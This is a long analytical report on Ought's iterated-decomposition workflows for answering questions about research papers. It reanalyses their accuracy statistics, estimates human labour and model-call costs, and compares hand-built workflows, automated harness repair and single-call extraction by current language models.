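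The accuracy figures are hard to compare with other results on QASPER because most researchers report F1. Ought's best workflow had an F1 of 32%, about the same as the 33.6% that Dasigi and colleagues got in 2021 from a much smaller model trained on the dataset. Dasigi and colleagues also compared people's answers with each other's and got an F1 of about 61%. Nobody marked the 2021 model's answers by meaning, so it is unclear whether it would also have come close to 69% accuracy.

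Some of the 31 answers that Ought marked wrong may have been right. Dasigi and colleagues checked the expert answers to 100 questions and judged about a quarter of the answers incorrect, although nearly every question had at least one correct answer. Ought could therefore have marked a correct answer wrong because it differed from an expert's mistaken one, particularly on questions that only one expert had answered.

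## How far the reported accuracy gains can be trusted

Some of Ought's percentages are based on very few answers. In placebo description, for example, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, or from 5 correct answers out of 20 to 13. The table gives the main results as counts, with 95% intervals showing the range of true accuracy that fits each score reasonably well.

| Task | Baseline | Final workflow | Gain in points | p-value |
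|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo classification | 34 of 48 (57–82%) | 47 of 48 (89–100%) | 27 (13 to 41) | 0.0004 |
| Placebo description | 5 of 20 (11–47%) | 13 of 20 (43–82%) | 40 (9 to 62) | 0.025 |
| Adherence | 71 of 135 (44–61%) | 95 of 135 (62–77%) | 18 (6 to 29) | 0.004 |
| QASPER | 38 of 100 (29–48%) | 69 of 100 (59–77%) | 31 (17 to 43) | below 0.0001 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. For placebo description, the two versions gave 18 correct answers between them. If the two versions were equally accurate, chance would split those 18 at least as unevenly as 5 and 13 about one time in 40. Reppert and colleagues report the same p-values for the two placebo tasks but 0.006 for adherence, which is the result for 94 correct answers. Their error table lists 40 errors, which leaves 95 correct answers, but the difference is too small to matter.

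The intervals use Wilson's method because the textbook formula is unreliable for small samples. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small test sets. With 100 questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

All four gains are probably real, but their sizes are uncertain. For placebo description, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 62 points.

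### Shared questions and shared papers

The two versions answered the same questions, but Fisher's test treats them as if they had answered different ones. A paired test, which uses only the questions where their results differ, would be better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons because questions that are hard for one system tend to be hard for another, and comparing question by question removes that source of noise.

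Ought didn't publish the individual answers, but the totals limit the possible results of a paired test. The paired p-value is 0.008 if the final placebo workflow kept all 5 of the baseline's correct descriptions and added 8, and 0.10 if it lost all 5 and gained 13 others. It exceeds the conventional threshold of 0.05 if the workflow lost 3 or more. For the other three tasks, the p-value is below 0.05 however much the two sets of correct answers overlap.

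The adherence results have a different problem, which is that the 135 arms are not independent evidence. In one trial, 49 of 63 participants across both groups completed six weeks of treatment. That figure is presumably the reference answer for both arms, so a workflow that finds the sentence reporting it gets two answers right. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that answers cluster by trial and paper, and that the true p-value is therefore "somewhat higher" than the one they give.

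How much allowing for clusters raises the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) depends on how closely the answers within a paper agree. Miller measured the effect on three public test sets. Allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on one with about 16 questions per passage, but added only 10% on another with about three.

Ought's adherence arms may come from the same 47 papers as its placebo trials, or about three arms per paper. A 10% increase in the standard error would leave the p-value below 0.01. In the worst case, where all the arms in a paper are right or wrong together, the standard error would grow by about 70% and the p-value would rise to roughly 0.08. Clustering by paper matters less for the other tasks, because most of the placebo papers contain a single trial, and among 100 questions drawn at random from QASPER's 1,585 papers, only a few would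 share a paper with another.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure for adherence. The final workflow got only 16 more arms right than always answering "not mentioned" would have (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.06). But always giving that answer would never find any adherence information. On the 56 arms that had some, the baseline gave at most 5 correct answers and the final workflow gave at least 28, based on the error counts. Neither chance nor clustering is likely to explain an increase that large, and it is better evidence for the repairs than the rise in overall accuracy from 53% to 70%.

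### Whether Ought held out the test sets

Reppert and colleagues write that their headline scores come from held-out test sets and that they had separate papers for development. But the error counts in their diagnoses match the baseline's error counts on the test sets, for both the placebo questions and adherence.

One innocent explanation is that Ought chose its repairs using development papers and counted the test errors afterwards to illustrate the problem for readers. Ought may instead have read the test errors first and designed the repairs in response. The order of the paper fits this second explanation better, since it presents the adherence errors as the reason for starting with selection. But research papers often describe events in a tidier order than they happened, so this isn't strong evidence.

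Even if Ought did read the test errors first, how much that weakens the reported gains depends on what it decided from them. Starting with selection was probably too broad a decision to matter much, but more specific choices could fit the test set more closely. One is the cut-off for the "not mentioned" score, which Ought chose by looking at real scores, though it doesn't state which papers they came from. Another is the placebo workflow's rule that a single "No" paragraph overrides every "Yes".

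Ought also scored several versions on the same test set and reported the best one as its headline result. For adherence, it scored six repaired versions. If all six had been equally accurate, the best would still have scored about 5 points above their average by luck, or somewhat less because the versions share most of their steps. The best version scored 11 points above the average, so luck can't easily explain its whole lead.

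The usual remedy is to correct the p-values for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this for every comparison the user ran, including any they might not report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons against the baseline, the p-value for adherence would rise from 0.004 to about 0.02.

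QASPER is the cleanest of the three tests because Ought had settled on the methods and the cut-off beforehand and other people had written the reference answers. The version that had performed best on adherence also performed best on QASPER. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a review of how researchers test agents, recommends holding out material at the level of generality the developer is claiming. A workflow meant only to find placebos should therefore be tested on unseen trials, but Ought wanted methods that work for questions in general, so it needed to test them on unseen kinds of question, which QASPER provided.

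None of the three tests rules out bias in the marking. Reppert and colleagues don't report hiding from the marker which workflow wrote each answer. This matters little for placebo classification, but a marker who knows which answer came from the new workflow could be more generous about whether a description is "reasonably accurate and complete". Ought's corrections to the reference answers during evaluation could also favour the new workflow.

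Reppert and colleagues also don't explain why only 48 of the 61 trials in the placebo test set have classification scores. If the baseline had been right on the other 13 and the final workflow wrong on all of them, both would have scored 47 out of 61 and there would be no gain. That is very unlikely, but they could have ruled it out by explaining why those scores are missing.

### What caused the gains

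The final workflows differ from the baseline in up to three ways. They read more of the paper, some use demonstrations, and some split the reasoning into more steps. Only the last is the kind of decomposition that most interested Ought.

The new selection step contributed 8 of the 17 points gained on adherence and 17 of the 31 gained on QASPER. Demonstrations in the generation step contributed the rest. The evidence for each contribution is weaker than the evidence for the total gain. On adherence, both contributions have p-values above 0.1. On QASPER, the p-value is about 0.02 for selection and about 0.06 for demonstrations, although Reppert and colleagues describe the improvement from demonstrations as significant. A paired test might well support these gains. The better evidence for demonstrations is that they helped on all four questions Ought tried them on.

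The new selection step ranked paragraphs with text-davinci-002, a much stronger model than monoT5, and passed on several paragraphs instead of one. Ought also tried the new ranking with only the top paragraph, but doesn't give separate accuracy figures for that version on adherence or QASPER. So it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain came from choosing better paragraphs and how much from supplying more of them. Ought didn't test demonstrations in the old one-paragraph workflow either, which would have shown whether they help when the model has little to read.

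For placebos, filling the prompt with as much of the paper as would fit scored about the same as the baseline, so more text alone wasn't enough to improve accuracy. Ought didn't run this comparison on adherence or QASPER, where more text may have mattered more.

There is little evidence that splitting the reasoning further helps. In the participant-flow study, pruning and added context each introduced a new reasoning step, and adherence was worse with either one than with selection alone. In the placebo study, the long chain of questions about trial arms contributed almost nothing to classification. The gain came from asking one simple question about every paragraph, which splits up the paper more than the reasoning.

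In the remaining study, on placebo descriptions, the workflow ranked paragraphs in pairs and answered from the best ones. It got 13 of 20 right, compared with 6 for the prompt filled with the paper, and Reppert and colleagues report a p-value of 0.06 for that comparison. Overall, the three studies give good evidence for checking every paragraph and for showing the model examples of good answers, but little evidence that breaking the reasoning into finer steps makes the answers more accurate.

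### What Ought did not measure

Reppert and colleagues don't report how much computation each answer takes. The baseline calls the large model once per question, while the "not mentioned" selection calls it once per paragraph and once more for the answer, so a paper with 50 paragraphs needs about 51 calls. A fair comparison would give the simpler method the same number of calls, for instance by having it answer from each of the top 50 paragraphs separately and then choose among the answers. Without such a test, some of the gain may come from using more computation, regardless of how the developer arranges the steps.

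Spending more does not always help, though. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six workflows in which several copies of GPT-4.1 work together with a simpler one run by a single controller. They used the same model, tools and scoring rules throughout, ran 3,302 tasks three times and recorded the tokens. Only one of the six workflows did better overall, by 3 points, and it used 27% more tokens. The most expensive used more than four times as many tokens as the single controller and scored nearly 2 points lower. (Fu and colleagues limited the number of steps and not the total tokens, so this isn't a comparison at equal cost either.)

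Their results also show that a conclusion can depend heavily on the choice of task. The most expensive workflow gained 22 points on a test of following instructions but got only 4% on competition mathematics, where the single controller got 49%. In a sample of its answers to school mathematics problems, discussion among the copies turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6. These workflows rely on debate and role-play more than Ought's do, so their results don't predict how Ought's would perform. But Ought's three tasks were all about research papers, which is a small basis for a general claim about decomposition.

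A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, but Reppert and colleagues report only one score for each workflow, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary from run to run. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the marks, and gives an example in which asking twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third.

The largest omission is a comparison with developers who worked on the same baseline without iterated decomposition. The case studies only compare workflows before and after Ought worked on them, and capable developers with a weak starting point and a set of reference answers would probably have improved the baseline somehow. To measure what iterated decomposition adds, a researcher could give several teams the same baseline, papers and time, and let only some of them read the traces.

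No other team appears to have published a replication of the case studies or a test of the full procedure, but other developers have reused the tool, ICE. *langchain visualizer* adapts ICE's trace viewer for LangChain, a popular library for joining language model calls. The visualizer's developer prefers ICE's display to LangChain's own, partly for the coloured prompts, but considers LangChain's better supported. By May 2025, 549 people had starred Ought's public code for ICE, and developers had made 68 copies of it for further development. Some developers therefore found the traces useful, but this isn't evidence about accuracy.

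### Checks for similar reports

Someone reading a report of this kind should look for:

- **The marks for every question, under every version.** With these, anyone can run a paired test, group the answers by paper and see which correct answers a repair lost.
- **A test set large enough for the claim.** Detecting a rise from 53% to 70% four times out of five takes about 130 independent cases per version. Detecting one from 61% to 70%, the size of the gain from demonstrations on adherence, takes about 440. A paired test usually needs fewer.
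- **A log of when the developers looked at the test set**, how many versions they scored on it and which cases they dropped. Ideally, they score the chosen version once more on papers that nobody has opened.
- **Scores for cheap alternatives**, such as a keyword rule, a constant answer, and a single prompt with the same text and examples as the workflow.
- **Tokens and cost per answer**, with at least one comparison in which the simple method can spend as much as the workflow.
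- **Marking by someone who doesn't know which version wrote the answer**, with the reference answers fixed beforehand or corrected for every version at once.

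## How much human work each workflow needs

Reppert and colleagues didn't report person-hours for any of their workflows or measure whether the work per workflow falls as a team builds more. Ought's other accounts from 2022 don't provide these figures either. In its August AMA, Ought described a team of ten that tested Elicit partly with contractors, but gave no hours. The agenda and video outline for its September lab meeting cover the accuracy of the placebo workflow but not the time it took.

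A few details hint at how much human work each workflow needed. One person ran the placebo study, two ran the studies of participant flow and NLP papers, and one more wrote most of the reference answers. In April 2022, Ought still listed working with the full text of papers among its plans, and by 16 September it was presenting results for the placebo workflow, so that workflow probably took less than six months. This is only a loose upper limit on the human work, because the people involved were also doing other things.

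### Where the time goes

Producing reference answers probably takes the most time. Two contractors and a reviewer worked on each one, so the 135 arms in the adherence test set needed 270 contractor answers and 135 reviews, not counting development papers. For 79 of those arms, the correct answer was that the paper had no adherence information, and a person has to go through the whole paper to be sure of that.

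Elicit still had this problem after it became a separate company. Elicit's *Trust at scale* (July 2024) describes writing and correcting reference answers for complicated papers as "extremely time consuming". By then Elicit had stopped using Surge, because good instructions were hard to write and the contractors generally lacked specialist knowledge. Its staff were instead building a set of hundreds of verified answers to Elicit's preset questions, which they reused whenever they switched to a new model or tried a new extraction method. So a team produces reference answers only once per question, however many versions of the workflow it tests.

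The time spent reading traces is harder to estimate. The experts who labelled failed runs for Zhang and colleagues took about 27 minutes per run. At that rate, reading the traces for the 14 missed placebos would have taken just over six hours. Ought's workflows have fewer places to look for a fault, so reading their traces was probably quicker.

For the prompt that imitated a textbook, someone had to pick 13 excerpts from four papers, comment on each excerpt, and summarize what each paper reported about adherence. Demonstrations took much less work because Ought made them from reference answers it already had for its development papers.

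Each new version of a workflow also has to be marked. Ought scored seven versions of the participant-flow workflow on 235 answers each, if the stated sample sizes are right. Those 1,645 marks would take about 27 hours at an assumed minute each. Using a model to do the marking removes most of this work. Elicit reports that checking such a model against human marks takes less than a day, but the team has to repeat the check whenever it changes the marking model or its prompt. Partly for this reason, Elicit was still using older versions of GPT-4 to mark extracted data in 2024.

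Ought explicitly limited labour for only one step, allowing a few hours of expert labelling to train its small selection model. This was a rule for choosing methods, not a measurement of time spent. It did not include the additional work of producing reference answers and marking, or the developers' own time.

### One question or many

Ought designed the placebo workflow's questions about trial arms, and its rule for combining the answers, specifically to find placebos, so they would be little help with a question about something like sample size. Only the method of ranking paragraphs and answering from the best ones can clearly be reused for other questions.

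The general workflow contains almost nothing specific to any one question, and Ought applied it to QASPER by changing only the examples. Most of those examples were about other questions, which suggests that one set of examples can work for a whole field.

The amount of human work matters for questions that Elicit's users typed in rather than chose from the 20 or so preset ones. A typed question has no reference answers, and no developer sees it before the user gets a reply. The human work per question therefore has to be close to zero, which leaves no time to build a placebo-style workflow.

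The general selection method was much less accurate than the purpose-built workflow at describing placebos, though. Ought doesn't report trying demonstrations on that task, so it's unclear how much they would have narrowed the gap.

### A simple cost model

Let F be the hours of work that all the questions share, such as building tools and setting up the marking. Let c be the hours that each question adds. Then n questions take

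H(n) = F + c × n

The hours in this table are invented, to show how the two designs compare.

| Invented hours | Separate workflow for each question | One general workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work (F) | 40 | 160 |
| Reference answers, per question | 20 | 20 |
| Traces, prompts and code, per question | 50 | 5 |
| Marking, per question | 10 | 5 |
| Total per question (c) | 80 | 30 |
| **Total for 1 question** | 120 | 190 |
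| **Total for 20 questions** | 1,640 | 760 |
| **Total for 200 questions** | 16,040 | 6,160 |

The general workflow needs 120 more hours at the start and saves 50 on each question, so it takes less work overall from the third question on. If it saved only 10 hours per question, the two designs would break even at 12 questions. With 20 preset questions, Elicit would still have saved time. A team with a single question would need fewer hours overall with a workflow built for that question.

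In this example, 25 of the general workflow's 30 hours per question are spent testing whether it works, through reference answers and marking. A team could save most of that time by testing only 20 of its 200 questions and spending an hour on each of the others, for a total of 940 hours. But the team wouldn't know if the general method did badly on one of the untested questions, as it did on placebos.

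The model also leaves out maintenance. A prompt that works with one language model may work less well with the next. If each change of language model required five hours of rechecking and repair per workflow (also an invented figure), a team with 200 separate workflows would spend 1,000 hours on every change. Such changes can be frequent. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought and Elicit, said in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that Elicit had been using Google's Gemini two months earlier, but he wasn't sure whether it still was.

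### What it costs to run a workflow

Human work depends mainly on the number of questions, while running costs also grow with the number of papers. This table gives the number of calls to the large model needed to answer one question about a 60-paragraph paper.

| Workflow | Calls |
|---|---|
| Elicit baseline | 1 |
| "Not mentioned" selection, then generation | 61 |
| Placebo workflow | about 350 |
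| Placebo workflow without the questions about arms | about 130 |

The placebo figures assume a trial with two arms, which needs four knockout tournaments of about 70 comparisons each. The tournaments make 280 calls, the question asked of every paragraph adds 60, and the remaining steps add six. More than 60% of all calls come from the questions about arms, which contributed almost nothing to accuracy.

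The number of calls can make a workflow look more expensive than it is, because most providers charge by the amount of text. Suppose the paper has 6,000 words, or 100 per paragraph. The instructions add about 80 words to each call, so the 60 selection calls process about 11,000 words, less than twice the length of the paper. Comparing paragraphs in pairs costs more, because the 280 comparisons process 56,000 words from the paper, more than nine times its length, plus the instructions.

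*DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automatically rewrites programs that process documents. On 50 legal contracts, a program with one prompt per contract cost $0.08 to run. The rewritten program, with 21 narrower prompts and a step to combine the results, cost $1.46, which is 18 times as much but less than three cents more per contract. If a developer's time costs $50 an hour, one hour costs as much as the extra model calls for about 1,800 contracts.

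Human work is the main expense for a small review, but it may not be for a service like Elicit. Asking 20 questions about each of 1,000 such papers would take 1.2 million model calls with the "not mentioned" method.

### Training one model to replace the workflow

A developer could reduce this cost by distillation, which here means training a single model to give directly the answer that the workflow reaches in many steps. Ought listed distillation among its future research directions at the September lab meeting. For one of its workflows, it might go like this:

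1. Run the finished workflow on several thousand papers that nobody has labelled, and save each question, paper and answer.
2. Discard doubtful answers, such as those that change when the workflow runs again.
3. Train one model to produce the answer from the question and the paper alone.
4. Test it on the held-out cases that the developer used for the workflow.

Training a new model on a workflow's answers takes little human work, but the model also learns the workflow's mistakes. Ought's best adherence workflow missed the adherence information for about a third of the trial arms that had some. Training on those cases would teach the new model to answer "not mentioned" when the information is there. Running the workflow twice wouldn't catch a mistake that it makes every time. One earlier method that Reppert and colleagues review trained a model only on reasoning that led to a correct answer,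 but this requires reference answers for the training cases.

The new model would also have no steps to inspect. If it got a paper wrong, the developer would have to look for the cause in the workflow, and might not find it there.

Distilling a single step would avoid much of this trouble. For example, a developer could train a small model to predict the large model's "not mentioned" scores. The small model would replace 60 of the 61 large-model calls, and the trace would still contain the selected paragraphs.

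### Six steps towards automating the loop

Reppert and colleagues listed six things that would have to happen before language models could run the loop themselves. Nearly four years later, progress on them is uneven.

1. Faster iteration, so that a programmer could improve a workflow many times a day. This has largely happened, since agents can now carry out whole rounds of diagnosis and repair on their own.
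2. More complex decompositions. Reppert and colleagues considered most existing ones fairly simple, even those with hundreds of calls. Elicit's founders told The Cognitive Revolution that it can now apply one process to 10,000 documents, genes or drugs, but that is an increase in scale more than in complexity.
3. Better tools for getting from a wrong result to its cause and then to a possible repair. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) presents one, in which people write notes on a program's outputs while a language model helps them improve prompts and split up steps.
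4. Versions of these tools that language models can use, so that they can learn to diagnose and repair workflows. Researchers published at least two systems of this kind in 2026.
5. Less separation between designing a workflow and running it. When a user makes a request, Elicit's research agent now writes a short program in a language that Elicit designed for the purpose, and the program then runs as written. Debugging during a run is less advanced. In DocETL, for instance, a step that fails a check runs again with information about the failure, but the step itself stays the same.
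6. Distillation and other ways of making complex workflows cheaper. Stuhlmüller described one of the other ways, in which a large model plans the work and hands simpler tasks to smaller models.

With Elicit's agent, nobody at Elicit has to design a workflow for each typed question. The work shared across questions was still considerable. Elicit began rebuilding its product around agents in March or April 2025 and spent much of the following year on it.

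### Agents that repair workflows

DocETL needs no reference answers to improve a program. The user writes a simple version, and agents propose ways of splitting its steps, write their own prompts for checking the outputs, and compare the results on sample documents. On the legal contracts, the share of relevant clauses the program found rose from 43% to 72%, and precision rose from 34% to 40%. Finding these improvements cost $1.58 in model calls. On a task with video game reviews, the rewritten program invented fewer reviews but was slightly worse at telling positive reviews from negative (65.0% against 66.4%).

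Shankar and colleagues could measure the gain on contracts because experts had already labelled them. A user without labels may well get a better program, but won't know how accurate it is.

Systems that learn from failed runs need correct answers, or at least a way to tell success from failure. Most of this research is about agents that use tools, and researchers call the prompts, tools and code around the model its harness. A workflow like Ought's is a simple harness. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessFix, which comes close to automating Ought's loop. HarnessFix reads the traces of failed runs, finds the steps responsible, and groups similar failures. It then changes the relevant code or prompts and keeps the change if it helps on a separate set of tasks without breaking too many that worked before.

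Chen and colleagues compared HarnessFix with GEPA, which rewrites only prompts, and Meta-Harness, which rewrites code using traces and the scores of earlier versions. The last four columns give the share of test tasks completed.

| Tasks | Used for repair | Used for testing | Starting harness | GEPA | Meta-Harness | HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions (GAIA) | 90 | 60 | 43.3% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
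| Software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 150 | 100 | 45.3% | 46.7% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| Everyday apps (AppWorld) | 135 | 90 | 36.7% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 51 | 34 | 17.6% | 19.6% | 23.5% | 26.5% |

HarnessFix improved the starting harness by 6 to 18 points. It also beat the best human-designed harness on all four sets of tasks, by 2 to 9 points, but on three of them the lead was only one or two tasks. GEPA's small gains suggest that most of these failures needed changes to the code as well as the wording. All the figures in the table are for GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025 that also did the repairs, so current models could well do better.

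No one read traces to get these results, but repair relied on 51 to 150 tasks with known outcomes, and testing on another 34 to 100. Ought's placebo test set, by comparison, had 61 trials. If agents took over all the work on traces, prompts and code in the cost model, 20 questions would still take people 640 hours with separate workflows and 660 with a general one. That would remove the main reason to prefer a general workflow for preset questions. Nearly all the remaining hours would go on reference answers and marking.

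HarnessFix also depends on past human work, because it chooses from a list of repair types that Chen and colleagues derived from how developers had fixed 30 open-source agents. They used about 57,780 bug reports, code changes and similar records. A language model did much of the sorting, and people checked its work.

In *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares successful runs with failed ones before it changes the harness. It then checks that the target tasks improve, that some tasks that worked before still work, and that the new code is actually used. Adding this diagnosis and these checks to Meta-Harness produced harnesses that scored 21.6 points higher on average on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. A slightly stricter check, on whether a new step ever changes an answer, might have alerted Ought to the questions about arms in its placebo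 workflow.

At Elicit, people still decide what the product should do and step in when the agents can't finish a job. According to Stuhlmüller in The Cognitive Revolution, an employee can mark a request in the company's chat with an emoji, and agents then write a specification, make the change, test it and review the code. In June 2026, 30 to 50 changes a week went through this system without human help. These were changes to Elicit's software in general, so this figure doesn't measure how many workflow repairs agents can handle. The main obstacle to automating more was the models' inability to reliably detect when a person was needed. Stuhlmüller said it wouldn't be good enough for a model to be right only 80% of the time when it judged a change safe to review automatically, so Elicit sends doubtful cases to its staff.

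## When a hand-built workflow beats asking one model directly

For most questions about a single paper, a developer should first try giving a current model the whole paper in a single call. A hand-built workflow is more likely to do better when the material is too long for the model to use well, or when a task has so many dependent steps that small errors add up. A model that chooses its own steps can also handle long material and requires less human work, but its accuracy and cost vary more.

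### What current models have made unnecessary

Ought's workflows compensated for a model that could read only about 3,000 words at a time, a ranking model that often selected the wrong paragraph, and prompts that didn't make clear what a good answer should contain.

The limit on input length no longer matters for single papers. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) gave eight surgical studies to GPT-5.2. The input averaged about 48,000 tokens per study, nearly twelve times what text-davinci-002 could handle. A model that reads the whole paper also doesn't need the separate selection step that caused most of the Elicit baseline's errors.

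A model may use a text poorly even when the text fits in the prompt. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, note that leading models can reliably find one hidden phrase among a million tokens. But on OOLONG, a test where the model must label nearly every entry in a long list and then combine the labels, GPT-5 scored 44% with 131,000 tokens. On a version that requires comparing the entries in pairs, it scored 0.1% with only 32,000 tokens. Questions about placebos are closer to finding a phrase, since the answer is usually in a few passages.

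Unclear instructions are still a problem because they don't specify how much detail a reviewer wants. Most of the errors Vivekanantha and colleagues found were missing details. General advice in the prompt does little about this. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that, in a test of three older models on 36 studies, asking them to reason step by step or check their own work changed the share of error-free background entries by at most 3.4 points. A written definition of a complete answer, or a few demonstrations, would address the problem more directly.

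### Extracting data from trials

Elicit grew out of Ought's workflows, so comparing it with a general chatbot roughly tests whether purpose-built extraction is still worth having. In July 2024, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues ran Elicit and GPT-4o on 30 articles (*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, 2025). Each tool extracted the study design, the population and one outcome specific to the review, and the researchers compared the results with data that two people had extracted independently.

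Elicit found all the relevant data in 80 of 90 cases and GPT-4o in 76. The difference in recall was 3 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 12, so the study was too small to rule out a useful advantage for Elicit. On the review-specific outcome, the hardest of the three items, Elicit found all the relevant data in 22 of 30 articles and GPT-4o in 21.

The general tool did better in a larger comparison, *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method*, which used papers from glaucoma reviews. Elicit was accurate in 51% of 1,274 responses and ChatPDF, a chatbot for uploaded documents, in 60%. Elicit left out more answers (22% against 18%) but gave slightly fewer wrong ones. Both studies compared finished products, so they can't show what Elicit's internal steps contributed.

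*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest recent test to Ought's placebo task. In August and September 2024, the researchers ran Elicit on 20 randomized trials and compared its answers with summaries that trained reviewers had written and double-checked. They expanded Elicit's question about the intervention to cover what the control group received. For this question, Elicit matched or improved on the human summary in 3 of the 20 trials, left out something important in 14, and gave different or wrong information in 3. Across all seven questions, 46% of its answers were incomplete and 4% deviated from the human version. Some of the omissions may reflect different ideas about how much detail to include.

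More recent models do fairly well without a workflow. Vivekanantha and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the same prompt, which asked for 48 fields of information per study. Each model was fully correct in about 85% of the 384 fields. At least one of them was correct in 339 fields, or 88%. (The paper's abstract gives 365, or 95%, but its detailed counts add up to 339.) Running both models cost $3.22 in total, or less than a cent per field.

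Comparing two models' answers is an easy way to find errors, but it doesn't find them all. Both models were wrong or incomplete in 45 fields, so a reviewer who checked only disagreements could have missed many of them.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) reports similar accuracy on a much larger set. With no worked examples, GPT-5 averaged 82% per paper and GPT-4.1 78% on data from a review of 536 COVID-19 models. Fields with a single correct option were easier than those where several could apply.

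Current models have trouble keeping related facts together. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) tested extraction in five scientific fields and found weaknesses in linking values correctly, handling numbers and attributing evidence within a document. For example, a model could report a trial's dropout figure correctly but assign it to the wrong arm. A workflow that lists the arms and then asks about each one might help prevent this.

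### Workflows and single calls on the same papers

However, splitting up the extraction doesn't necessarily help. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared three approaches on 90 papers about intercropping, or growing two crops together. Each record had up to 42 fields and had to match a mixed plot with the right single-crop plots, so linking facts correctly was a large part of the task.

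Six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) tried each approach:

- In the direct approach, the model extracted the records from the whole paper in a single call.
- In the staged workflow, one step tagged the relevant passages and another built the records from them.
- In the multi-agent system, agents planned the work, used tools to label evidence, and then refined the records.

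The direct approach scored highest with all six models but was still far from reliable. Its best score was 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises wrong, unsupported and missing values.

Part of the lead came from counting runs with no usable output as empty answers. On papers where all three approaches produced records, the direct approach did best with four models, and the staged workflow and the multi-agent system did best with one each. Lu and colleagues read the outputs for eight papers and found that the staged workflow sometimes lost context when it reduced a paper to tagged passages. The multi-agent system carried early mistakes forward, and produced 15 records for a paper that had two.

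This is good evidence against adding steps by default, but it doesn't test iterated decomposition. Lu and colleagues chose their prompts in pilot runs and don't describe using the workflow's traces to repair it. A repaired version might have kept more context around each passage, but a developer could spend the same time improving the direct prompt.

For question answering, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted QASPER, the dataset of NLP questions that Ought had used. They hid each paper among ten others and added a clue to the question, such as an author's surname. Models either read all 11 papers or received three paragraphs that a search program had selected for similarity to the question. The table gives the average score, out of 1, from a model judge on 38 answerable questions.

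| Model | All 11 papers | Better of two selection methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.54 |

GPT-5's lead is about two questions, but all five models did better with the full papers, as did three open-weight models on a larger set of 200 questions. Models declined to answer 24–40% of the answerable questions when given selected paragraphs, compared with 13–18% when given the full papers. As on Ought's adherence task, the selection step had often missed the answer.

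These marks aren't comparable with Ought's 69% on QASPER, because the questions, the marker and the amount of text all differ. Ought's later workflows also selected paragraphs more carefully, by running a large model on each one. Banerjee and colleagues' results therefore count more against selecting paragraphs with little compute than against Ought's method.

A workflow still has to select passages when a collection is too large to read in full. In one test with 609 news articles, the top ten passages included at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. A developer searching a collection should therefore keep many more passages than seem necessary.

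A model can also cite its evidence in a single call. Banerjee and colleagues asked models to cite the numbered lines behind each answer. On a hard test with very long texts, this raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points, though it didn't help one open-weight model. The citations were sometimes incomplete. When an answer depended on two lines, GPT-5 cited each at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main line 65% of the time and the other 21%.

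### How the number of steps changes the result

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) explains such mixed results as a tradeoff between two problems. A model that keeps a whole task in one context makes more mistakes as the context grows. Starting each step with a fresh context avoids this, but each step loses some information when it passes a summary to the next. Splitting the task helps when the mistakes it prevents outweigh the information it loses.

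Their example is a model reconciling a ledger, one transaction per step. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is

g = −log(1 − ε)

The losses add up over the steps, and the chance of finishing without an error is e raised to minus the total. Anchan and Sen assume that the task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. With c tokens in context, g = 0.002 + 0.000005c, and each handoff adds 0.02. For L steps, the totals come to

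one context: 0.008L + 0.001L²

fresh context for every step: 0.0305L − 0.0215

The squared term makes the single context worse as the task gets longer.

| Steps | Chance of success, one context | Chance of success, fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% |

Anchan and Sen chose these values for illustration. They then measured both kinds of loss for a real model on a ledger task, and predicted that splitting the work into five-step pieces would start to beat asking the model directly at about 10 steps. The split version did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they didn't test shorter ledgers, so the crossover point is unconfirmed.

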